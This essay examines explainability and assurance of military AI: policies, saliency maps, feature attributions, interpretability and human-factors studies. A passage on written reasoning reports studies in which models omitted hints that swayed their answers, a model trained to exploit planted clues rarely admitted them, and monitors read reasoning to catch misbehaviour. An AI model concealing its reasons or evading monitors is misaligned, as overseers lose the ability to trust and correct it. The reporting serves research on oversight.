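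However, the analyst must be able to assess the reasons she is given. A common explanation for an image classifier is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected the score. If it highlights the back of the truck, the analyst still does not know whether the software mistook a load of drainpipes for rocket tubes. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who compare this kind of explanation to an estate agent saying that a price depends on the roof and the backyard without saying how.

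The third premise is much weaker for standards that apply to many decisions together. The rule that flags everyone with a prepaid phone is easy to read, but reading it does not reveal how unequally it treats civilians in districts A and B, because that depends on who uses such phones. Leblanc concludes that interpretability provides clarity but not a guarantee, because knowing exactly how a model uses apparently harmless variables is not enough to certify that it is fair. He adds that researchers mostly have to demonstrate fairness statistically.

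Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that interpretability can help people assess qualities such as fairness, and it can. A reader of an explanation may well notice, for example, that prepaid phones are a poor sign of membership in an armed group. But if she finds no such proxy, she still cannot conclude that the system is fair. This seriously limits the argument, because fairness is one of their main examples.

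Explanations do not settle disputes about the standard itself. An explanation may show two panels of lawyers where they disagree about a target, but someone still has to resolve the disagreement.

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that their field relied too much on "you'll know it when you see it", and they proposed three ways to test explanations. The most demanding is to have real experts do the real task, for instance to see if analysts catch more false flags when they have explanations. A less demanding test gives ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting the software's output from an input and an explanation. The least demanding involves no people and uses a formal proxy, such as the size of a decision tree. This test mainly suits the kinds of explanation that experiments with people have already validated.

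### What official policies require

Several armed forces have adopted explainability as a principle, usually in loose terms. *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (2025), from the Dutch research institute HCSS, lists as early examples the Pentagon's five ethical principles of 2020 and the four that Singapore's defence ministry established in 2021.

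The closest American principle is that AI should be "traceable". According to the Department of Defense's *Memo Outlines DOD Plans for Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, this means that relevant personnel have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its operation, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. A project could meet this requirement by documenting how engineers built and tested a classifier, without explaining why it flagged a particular truck.

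NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes "explainability and traceability" among its six principles, under which applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The alliance kept the principles when it revised the strategy in 2024 but, like the Pentagon, does not define "appropriately".

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires that relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. But it acknowledges that individual decisions can be difficult or impossible to explain in human terms, and states that "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems". Project teams must work out how much each group of users needs to understand. If they have a good reason not to give full visibility, such as security, they should find another way to achieve sufficient understanding.

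Two of the British rules involve something simpler than explaining a model's reasoning. Any document produced with AI must say so clearly, and where AI gives advice, the project should identify alternative sources of information and where they came from. Commanders would have known that a chatbot had contributed to the American intelligence report about the Chinese ship if the report had carried such a statement.

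The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) comes closest to proposing measurements. Written by a working group from industry, universities and defence ministries, it offers "food for thought" and binds nobody. The European Defence Agency's annex defines dozens of properties and suggests metrics for most of them. For availability, the share of time a system is usable, it gives an exact formula:

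availability = mean time to failure / (mean time to failure + mean time to recovery).

A system that runs for 990 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to restore is available 99 per cent of the time. For explainability, the annex suggests measuring how relevant information is to answering a set of standard questions, but an explanation can be relevant to the question "why did you flag this truck?" and still be false. For interpretability, the annex refers to methods such as LIME, which produces explanations but does not measure how good they are. For bias, the whole entry is "use a statistical approach", and for weapon autonomy and certification the metric is "None".

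*Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, notes that there are no clear guidelines on how far commanders must understand these systems. Off-the-shelf commercial products make a commitment to such understanding even harder to meet.

### Which American requirements still apply

The American principles seem to survive on paper, but with less force. In 2021 the Pentagon issued six tenets for responsible AI, which grew out of its earlier ethical principles. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's recent review, told KJZZ that the tenets are in a memo, "not a department instruction". Four of the ten officials GAO surveyed said their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026), which summarises a Defense News report. But the department has agreed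 to give the council a formal charter, as GAO recommended, so it has not formally abandoned the framework.

US policy is moving in a different direction. According to Defense One (2026), "responsible AI" was among the obstacles that Hegseth's January strategy set out to remove, and one of the strategy's headings reads "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". A presidential memorandum in June replaced the previous administration's policy on AI in national security. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, summarises its section on assurance as requiring AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, a list that does not include explainability.

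The memorandum also orders an update of the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the existing directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement does not imply that people must be able to see the software's reasons.

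Under new contract guidance, vendors may have to supply documentation of their language models, and officials can also ask about a model's training, evaluations and safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. These disclosures would help a buyer compare products, but an analyst could not use them to find out why a summary places a missile unit in a village.

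### Reliability without explanation

The British statement that performance is what matters has a well-known philosophical defence. In a 2019 article on black-box medicine, the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors often rely on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that these treatments worked justified their use. London concluded that demanding explanations from medical AI could harm patients if it meant using a less accurate system.

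A plausible explanation can also accompany a harmful treatment. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats can lead to sudden death. When researchers ran a randomised trial, more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on a placebo.

Doshi-Velez and Kim can accept all this, since they exempt systems well validated in real use from the need for explanation. The dispute is then about which military systems qualify. Aspirin stays the same from year to year, and doctors usually find out what happened to their patients. A targeting model may change every month, the enemy adapts to it, and often nobody learns whether a strike hit the right person. London's argument therefore works well for software that predicts engine failures, where mechanics soon find out whether a prediction was right, but is much weaker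 for software that identifies members of an armed group.

### Weapons that need no explanation

*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) applies a similar argument to weapons. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile homes in on signals typical of enemy radars, and a close-in defence system classifies aircraft and missiles as threats mainly by their speed and heading. A soldier who can reliably predict when such a weapon will or will not work can use it responsibly without knowing why it chose a particular target. Wood also considers some opaque systems acceptable. An AI pilot that fights other jets may make moves that nobody can explain, but it has little opportunity to hit the wrong kind of target.

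Wood thinks explanations of opaque systems with riskier jobs mainly help the engineers who design those systems and investigate their faults. He thinks soldiers benefit more from long practice with one system, much as people learn to work with animals in combat. The handler of an explosives dog, for example, cannot say how it recognises a scent, but learns when to trust it. Wood also warns that explainability could become a "check box". An army might assume that anyone can safely operate a system that explains itself, and then neglect the training needed to use it safely.

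Wood makes two assumptions that may not hold for decision support. He expects armies acting in good faith to set their systems conservatively, so that they miss real targets rather than flag civilians. Abraham's sources described the opposite in Gaza, where the army lowered the threshold on days without enough targets. Wood also assumes that people can predict when a system will fail. That is difficult with a learned system, whose failures can occur unpredictably among its successes, and harder if a new version arrives before the handler has got to know the old one.

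### Performance and explainability in the law of war

If a more explainable system is less accurate, an army has to decide how much accuracy to give up. Kwik and Van Engers argue in *Algorithmic fog of war* (2021) that using fully opaque AI in weapons could violate the law of war. Several duties under that law depend on people being able to foresee what a weapon will do and to explain afterwards what it did, although the law does not mention opacity. Their analysis mainly concerns physical systems such as armed robots, so it does not automatically apply to software that only advises a commander.

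Opacity also makes it harder to hold people accountable. The Asser Institute (2024), summarising their work, explains that it is difficult to blame someone for an outcome they could not reasonably have foreseen. An error by an unexplainable model might count as unforeseeable, in which case nobody would answer for it.

In *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), the same two scholars propose a rule for choosing between models. The law would set a minimum for both performance and explainability, and among the models that meet both, performance would take priority. Suppose an army has four models, the minimum accuracy is 85 per cent, and the minimum explainability is 2 on a scale from 0 to 5.

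| Model | Accuracy | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 1 |
| B | 92% | 3 |
| C | 88% | 5 |
| D | 80% | 5 |

The rule excludes A as too opaque and D as too inaccurate, and it ranks B above C. If lawyers raised the minimum explainability to 4, the army would have to choose C, which makes 40 more mistakes than B per 1,000 cases. The choice therefore depends on the minimum, and no treaty gives a figure. There is no agreed scale for explainability either, as the European metrics show.

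### Rudin's interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin disputes that armies and hospitals usually face this choice. In a 2019 paper, she argued that people should stop trying to explain black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use models that are interpretable from the start. One of her examples predicts whether an American defendant will be arrested again within two years:

- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
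- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- In all other cases, predict no arrest.

An algorithm learned these rules from data, and on the Florida records they are about as accurate as COMPAS, whose formula is a trade secret. A defence lawyer can see that her client's age and sex decided the outcome, and can challenge that. She can be certain that these are the real reasons, because the rules are the whole model. Rudin finds that such models can often match black boxes in accuracy when the data consist of meaningful features, such as ages and numbers of offences.

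This makes her proposal attractive for some decision-support tasks. A short set of rules based on temperature, vibration and hours of use might predict engine failures well enough, and a mechanic could check each rule. If an army insists on screening people by their phone records, its lawyers could at least see from a readable model which habits count as suspicious.

But Leblanc points out that interpretable models are often harder to train, because the algorithm has to find a good model among the few that people can read. They also leave some questions open, which Leblanc illustrates with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that all produce nearly the same straight line, y = 3 + 0.5x. In one, the points follow a curve, and in another, a single point determines the slope. Someone who saw only the line would know exactly how the model makes predictions, but not that it fits some of the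 data badly. Leblanc therefore recommends using explanation methods on interpretable models too, for example to find which training cases influenced the model most.

Rudin's approach is harder to apply to images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Her research group has built networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. An analyst could see that the software flagged a truck because its rear resembles a known rocket launcher, and decide whether she agrees. The network still calculates that resemblance in layers that the analyst cannot interpret.

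Nobody has built a readable model that writes summaries as well as a large language model. An intelligence office could instead use a simpler program that copies important sentences unchanged from the forty reports and gives the source of each. The program could not invent a missile unit, but it could mention a real one and leave out the sentence saying that the unit moved away last week.

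## Whether explanations are faithful and help their users

A program that copies sentences from the forty reports shows its sources by design. Most image classifiers and language models do not, so armed forces that want reasons for an output need methods that explain it afterwards. Researchers have tested whether these explanations give the real reasons and whether people can use them.

An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it reports what caused an output. An explanation can be faithful but useless, like a printout of ten million multiplications, or clear and persuasive but false.

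### Heat maps over an image

The simplest kind of saliency map, or heat map, uses the gradient. For each pixel, the software calculates how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. For a score S and an image x, the map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x.

If an increase of 0.01 in one pixel's brightness raises the score for "military vehicle" from 0.930 to 0.932, the slope is 0.2, and the software colours the pixel brightly. Pixels with slopes near zero stay dark. Guided BackProp refines this method by discarding negative values as it works backwards through the network, which makes the picture cleaner. GradCAM, another refinement, uses the slopes in a late layer of the network and produces a coarser patch of colour.

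A saliency map can look convincing when it highlights, for example, the back of a truck. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. One test replaced the network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, until none of its training remained. The other trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise random labels. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change a great deal in both tests.

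The gradient and GradCAM maps changed. The maps from Guided BackProp and a combined method, Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same even when every parameter was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. An analyst using either of these methods could see a neat outline of the truck even if the classifier had learned nothing about trucks.

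*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged this verdict because the test result depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object, most maps will highlight it, whatever the network has learned. The 2021 tests therefore used pictures made to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, Guided BackProp passed, and its maps highlighted the right object. So a method that failed in 2018 may still work on some tasks. Passing is also weak evidence, because the correct map for a real image is usually unknown.

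### Feature attributions

Many decision-support tools use named features instead of pixels, and their explanations give each feature a number. Suppose a tool scores how likely a truck is to be military using only whether its load is covered and whether it is near a base. The average score of all trucks is 0.10. The score is 0.20 given only that the load is covered, 0.50 given only that the truck is near a base, and 0.90 given both.

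How much of the rise from 0.10 to 0.90 comes from the cover depends on the order. Adding the cover first raises the score by 0.10, but adding it after the location raises it by 0.40. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages over all possible orders:

cover: ½ × (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.25

location: ½ × (0.50 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.55.

The two values add up to 0.80, the whole rise. For n features, the formula, which Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, also uses, is

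φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)).

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the average score when the features in S have this truck's values. With 30 features, there are more than 500 million such sets, so SHAP, the best-known software for this purpose, estimates the Shapley values.

An analyst who reads "location: 0.55" may conclude that the truck would score lower if it were further from the base. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that such conclusions are unreliable. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between this case's score and the average score. It is linear if, when the model adds up a separate term for each feature, each attribution depends only on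 that feature's own term.

The problem arises even with one feature. Suppose a tool uses only a truck's speed, its average score is 0.5, and a truck at 40 kilometres an hour also scores 0.5. Completeness requires speed's attribution to be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The attribution is 0 whether the score around 40 kilometres an hour is rising steeply, falling steeply or flat, so the analyst cannot use it to tell which.

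For any rule that turns attributions into a yes-or-no conclusion about the model's behaviour near one case, the theorem gives

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which a coin toss also achieves. A rule that recognises every rising score with a probability of at least 70 per cent cannot guarantee more than 30 per cent for falling ones.

This is a worst case over a rich class of models, and ordinary training might avoid the bad ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks on eight datasets. SHAP and a similar method, Integrated Gradients, performed close to guessing at identifying whether a feature mattered at all and in which direction it should change to raise the score. The plain gradient and other local methods could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method did about as badly as guessing.

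Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the feature more directly, by changing it in many copies of the case and running the model on each. The analyst could enter the same truck at 2, 5 and 20 kilometres from the base and compare the scores.

Retraining a model can also change its explanations without changing its accuracy. Longer trucks usually have more distance between their axles, so one training run may produce a model that relies on length, and the next a model that relies on axle distance. Both models can be equally accurate, and each attribution can correctly describe its own model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, reports unstable rankings of this kind in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. If a vendor delivers a new version every month, the top reason for flagging a truck may change even when the truck has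 not. The preprint suggests averaging the attributions of at least 25 models, which gives a steadier ranking but no longer describes the one model that the analyst is using.

### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The assistant might write that report 12 mentions a launcher, that report 31 places it near the village, and that a missile unit is therefore probably there. A junior officer would give a similar answer. But the model generated this reasoning too, and it may have left out something that determined the conclusion.

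Researchers test this by planting hints:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. They ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, because the hint very probably caused the switch.
4. They check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence in 59 per cent of such cases, compared with 7 per cent for the ordinary DeepSeek model.

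Anthropic published a larger test in 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and an answer that the prompt described as obtained without authorisation. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Both rates were lower on harder questions. The unfaithful accounts were longer on average than the faithful ones, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

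Chen and colleagues also trained a model on six tasks that gave it points for choosing a wrong answer that a planted clue pointed to. The model learned to do this on more than 99 per cent of the prompts, but in five of the six tasks it mentioned the clue less than 2 per cent of the time.

The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on the hints. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 59 per cent in one study and 39 per cent in the other. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a third study, with 445 logic puzzles, in which the same model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Explanations can also be unfaithful when no hint is planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found models that justified biased answers to ordinary questions without mentioning the bias, though reasoning models did this less.

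In an intelligence office, the most likely hint is the analyst's own opinion, as when she writes "we think the unit has moved to the village, please check the reports". A summary that agrees with her may cite only the reports, even if the model would have reached a different conclusion without her remark.

Supporters of written reasoning reply that a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but a long plan may require written steps. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor when a task was too hard to do without written reasoning. This supports using the text to catch some kinds of misbehaviour, which does not require a record of every influence on the model. Researchers use the term monitorability for how easily a monitor can do this. In September 2026, OpenAI reported lower monitorability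 of written reasoning in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The hint tests above used models from 2025 or earlier, so their percentages should not be applied to current models.

### Looking at a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to study a model's calculation directly instead of relying on the model's own explanation of it. At each layer, a language model represents its input as a long list of numbers, few of which stand for a single concept. Researchers train a second network to rewrite these numbers as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a very large set. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as the state of Texas. Researchers then trace which features affect which others, and alter some of them to see whether the output changes.

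In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it produced "Sacramento". This intervention is much better evidence of a cause than a heat map is, because it produced the change the researchers expected.

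The same study found a clear case of an unfaithful explanation. The model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the approximate sum and the other computing the last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Its training texts contain many descriptions of that method, so it could give one without describing its own computation.

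For now, the method is too slow and incomplete for an operations room. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work, and the assistant's forty reports run to about 20,000 tokens. The tools have probably improved since March 2025, but the method analyses a simplified copy of the model, so researchers have to check each finding on the original. Engineers could more readily use it to investigate one suspicious behaviour, for instance by looking for a feature that responds to sand and suppressing it to see whether the truck's score falls.

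### Using explanations to prove that a system is fair

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) prove in *XAudit* that, under strict conditions, an auditor with no access to a system's parameters can use explanations to show that the system ignores a feature such as a person's religion or home district. They consider linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. The auditor receives a counterfactual explanation, which is the most similar case that would have got the opposite answer.

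Suppose a tool flags a person when

3 × visits + 0 × district + 4 × calls

passes 10, and the auditor submits someone with no visits, district code 1 and no calls. The nearest case at the threshold has 1.2 visits, district code 1 and 1.6 calls. The changes are proportional to the weights, so the unchanged district code proves that the tool does not use district. One explanation is enough. Without explanations, the auditor would have to submit many pairs of people who differ only in their district, and could still miss an effect that appears in few pairs.

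The proof assumes that whoever holds the model answers truthfully. It also covers only whether a classifier uses a feature, and Yadav and colleagues deliberately leave out comparisons between groups. So the tool above, like the rule about prepaid phones, could still flag far more civilians in one district than in another. For decision trees, an auditor may need as many queries as the tree has branching points, and the proof does not extend to neural networks.

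An untruthful vendor could exploit a result by Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. They prove that for a given classifier, there is another with the same outputs on all realistic data whose explanations closely resemble almost any chosen picture. Their simplest example is a bank that discriminates against women. If tax is always 40 per cent of income, then

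0.4 × income − tax = 0

for every applicant. The bank can add a large multiple of this expression to its formula without changing a single decision, but income and tax now dominate the explanation, and gender appears unimportant.

The same thing happens with images, because realistic pictures vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. If 10,000-pixel images vary in only about 100 independent ways, training leaves the classifier's slopes in the other 9,900 directions undetermined, and a manipulator can set them freely. The resulting explanation differs from the one the manipulator chose by an average squared error of at most 100/10,000, or 0.01, on the scale used in the proof.

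Some audits based on explanations may still work despite this result. The theorem covers only the gradient and two related methods, although Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe it as proof that no method of a broad class can reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones. Anders and colleagues also propose a modified kind of explanation that is much harder to manipulate. An auditor with access to the bank's model could change the recorded gender and see whether the decision changes. A suspicious explanation is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a clean one from a vendor with an interest in the outcome is weak evidence that the model is fair.

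### DARPA's programme on explainable AI

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it helps people make better decisions. DARPA funded the best-known attempt to test whether explanations do this, the four-year Explainable AI (XAI) programme, which began in 2017. One of its motivating cases was an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from software and must decide which to forward.

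*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program: A Retrospective* (2021), by David Gunning and colleagues, reviews the programme's studies, which had about 12,700 participants, most of them unsupervised, for instance online. Participants generally preferred systems that gave explanations. But explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of reading them could cancel out the benefit. Explanations helped more when the software was wrong, and particularly in unusual cases. This is encouraging for the commander, who most needs a warning in those cases. However, the review comes from people involved in the programme, and most participants were not experts facing real consequences.

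Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found 128, or 0.7 per cent, that tested their explanations on people. Some of those only asked participants whether they found a system explainable, and many used students instead of the pilots or doctors who would use the system in practice.

The true share is probably higher than 0.7 per cent, because the search counted only papers with phrases such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences found user tests in one in five. Suh and colleagues note that even if the true share were ten times higher, it would be only 7 per cent.

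### Do explanations improve decisions?

Existing experiments give mixed results. In several, explanations made people trust the AI more without helping them tell when it was right. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people an AI assistant about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong, so they did no better with explanations than with just a confidence score.

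Expertise does not necessarily protect people from this. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from case notes and X-rays. Their accuracy was 73 per cent without AI. Some then received advice from a deliberately biased model, for example one that diagnosed pneumonia on the basis of age. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points with the advice alone and by 9.1 points when heat maps accompanied it, a small difference that could easily be chance. The maps highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, much like a map that highlights the sand beside a truck.

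Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. The table gives the average difference, in standard deviations, between human–AI teams and several alternatives, so that different tasks can be compared.

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
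| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI beat people alone | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but when the AI was better than the person, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. People evidently overruled the AI in the wrong cases. Explanations made no significant difference to these results. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, before today's language models were common, and the average includes both good and bad explanations.

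Explanations may work when they make an answer easier to check. In five experiments with 731 people, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had participants solve mazes with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard and the explanation made mistakes easy to spot, people relied less on wrong answers. They did not check when reading the explanation was as much work as solving the maze. Unlike a list of 40 Shapley values, a citation that opens at the right line of a ship's manifest resembles the explanations that made mistakes easy to spot.

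### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that a convincing explanation can worsen this bias by giving users the illusion that they understand the system. They offer arguments and examples rather than a new experiment, but the results from Bansal and colleagues are consistent with their claim.

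Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Participants also gave more weight to advice when told that its source was highly competent.

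The participants were members of the public. A trained air defence crew might do better, or worse if its training encourages trust in the system. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado over the border between Iraq and Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. A British inquiry found that the rules for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. Engineers had written the software's rules, so in principle anyone could have explained the classification, but the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the readable rules were more useful to the investigators afterwards.

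### Explanations that come with a proof

Some researchers respond to the problem of faithfulness by replacing estimates with logic. Marques-Silva defines an explanation as a set of features that guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. For a classifier κ that gives input v the label c, a set X is sufficient if

for every x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, κ(x) = c.

The set must also be irreducible, meaning that removing any feature breaks the guarantee. To find such a set, a program starts with all the features and removes them one by one. After each removal, a verifier checks whether the guarantee still holds. If it doesn't, the program puts the feature back.

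Suppose such a program finds that "covered load" and "near a base" are sufficient to flag the truck. The commander then knows for certain that neither the hour nor the owner's district could have changed the result, but she still does not know whether the truck is military.

Logic-based explanations can contradict Shapley values. One of Marques-Silva's examples is a classifier with four yes-or-no inputs, small enough to check by hand. For one case, the first and second inputs guarantee the answer, and so do the second and fourth. The third input belongs to no such set, but its Shapley value is 0.083, while that of the fourth is exactly 0. An analyst who relied on the Shapley values would look into the third input and ignore the fourth. Shapley values measure an input's average contribution rather than whether it helps guarantee the answer, but a user who sees only a ranked list may not know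 this.

Marques-Silva acknowledges that the main limitation is scale. An image of 10,000 pixels could require 10,000 checks, each as hard as the robustness proofs described earlier, and a sufficient set of several thousand pixels would be hard for an analyst to interpret. Rudin's readable models make the checks much easier, but Marques-Silva and colleagues found that the path through a decision tree, which is the obvious explanation of its answer, often includes tests that did not affect that answer.

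People also struggle with exact statements. Ho Chit Siu, Kevin Leahy and Makai Mann (2023) showed 62 people formal rules for a robot in a game of capture the flag and asked whether the rules would keep it safe and let it win. Participants were right 45 per cent of the time. They tended to approve inadequate rules, and those who already knew formal methods were especially overconfident.

### Explanations for developers and investigators

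A more modest proposal, close to Wood's, is to give explanations mainly to the people who build, test and investigate systems, because they have days instead of seconds and can test what an explanation suggests. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used heat maps to examine a classifier that recognised horses well. The maps highlighted a copyright notice in the corner of many horse pictures. To test whether the classifier relied on the notice, the researchers pasted it onto a photograph of a sports car, and the classifier labelled the car a horse.

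In a 2022 study, Adebayo and three colleagues trained models to rely on artificial clues, some as subtle as a slight blur in the background. The explanation methods they tested were poor at revealing a clue that the user did not already suspect, and sometimes pointed to one that the model did not use. A developer who suspects that the tank classifier relies on sand can confirm it quickly, but reasonable-looking maps do not rule out a problem.

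Martens and colleagues point out that developers, users and auditors need different things from an explanation. A developer wants detail that would overwhelm an operator, while an auditor wants documentation. Some explanations also reveal secrets. "The truck would not have been flagged with an open load" is useful to an analyst, but an enemy who captured her screen could use it to avoid being flagged. Restricting detailed explanations to engineers and investigators reduces that risk, but the officer who approves the strike then has to rely on their work instead of judging the software's reasons herself.

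### Deciding before seeing the software's answer

Another proposal is to have the analyst record her own judgement of the truck before seeing the classifier's score and explanation. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this design and two others that slow people down, in an experiment with 199 participants. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations with these designs than with ordinary explanations, though they still accepted some. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced this error, so an army that chose its software by user satisfaction might well reject those designs.

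Deciding first takes time, and Abraham's sources described checks of about 20 seconds per target in Gaza. But it produces a record of every disagreement. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, only the analysts were right about 90 and only the software about 60. If the only choice is between "military" and "not military", the two disagree about exactly those 150 images, and a second analyst can concentrate on them. She will not review the 50 images that both got wrong, because the analyst and the software agree on them.

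## Other grounds for relying on an unproven system

An army may want to use the classifier even though nobody can prove its labels correct and its heat maps may mislead. It can still support that decision by setting out its whole argument for using the classifier, putting a simple rule between the classifier and the commander, training people until they know how the classifier tends to behave, or restricting what anyone may do with the output.

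### A written case for the classifier

An assurance case is a structured, documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work in the Pentagon's central AI office, adapt the method to military AI in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. Their top-level claim for every system is that, within its defined scope, it will do what it is meant to do, without unacceptable risks, for as long as it is in service. Developers divide this into smaller claims that evidence can support.

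A short case for the vehicle classifier might run as follows:

- The claim is that, over one desert province this summer, at least 80 per cent of the boxes the classifier draws contain a military vehicle. That is good enough for analysts who use the boxes to decide where to look first.
- The argument is that the claim holds if the tested boxes resemble those the analysts will see, if the labels are right, and if somebody notices when conditions change.
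- The evidence is a random sample of 400 boxes from June's flights, of which 344 (86 per cent) contained a military vehicle. With 95 per cent confidence, the true share in June was above about 83 per cent. Analysts also label 50 new boxes every week.

Now suppose that in August an aid agency buys old army lorries and moves into a former army depot. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, describe a similar case, in which a site matches the pattern of earlier hostile ones but became a civilian supply point after engineers had collected the training data. If the agency's lorries account for 30 per cent of August's boxes, the share that contain a military vehicle is

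0.7 × 86% = 60%,

and the claim is false, although all the evidence from June is still correct.

Engineers call a doubt like this a defeater. The weekly check should reveal the problem, but only if the analysts who label the boxes know about the aid agency. They would then find only about 30 of the 50 boxes right, instead of 43. If they go by the image alone, they too will mark the old army lorries as military, and the weekly figure will stay at about 43.

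The written case makes such a doubt easier to address because it shows which step of the argument fails. The developers can then exclude the roads around the depot from the system's scope or collect new evidence. A single case can also expose gaps between specialists. Kapusta and colleagues give the example of security testers who look only for familiar software weaknesses and a safety board that checks only a robot's mechanical parts. Neither would discover that a doctored sensor input can make the robot move dangerously.

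However, the framework sets no minimum performance and no maximum risk. Developers define the criteria for each system, and the system counts as "assured" once the relevant people are confident enough in the case to accept it. A lenient reviewer can therefore accept a weak case. The framework also calls for reassessment after every major change, so a team that receives a new model every month would have to reopen its case each time.

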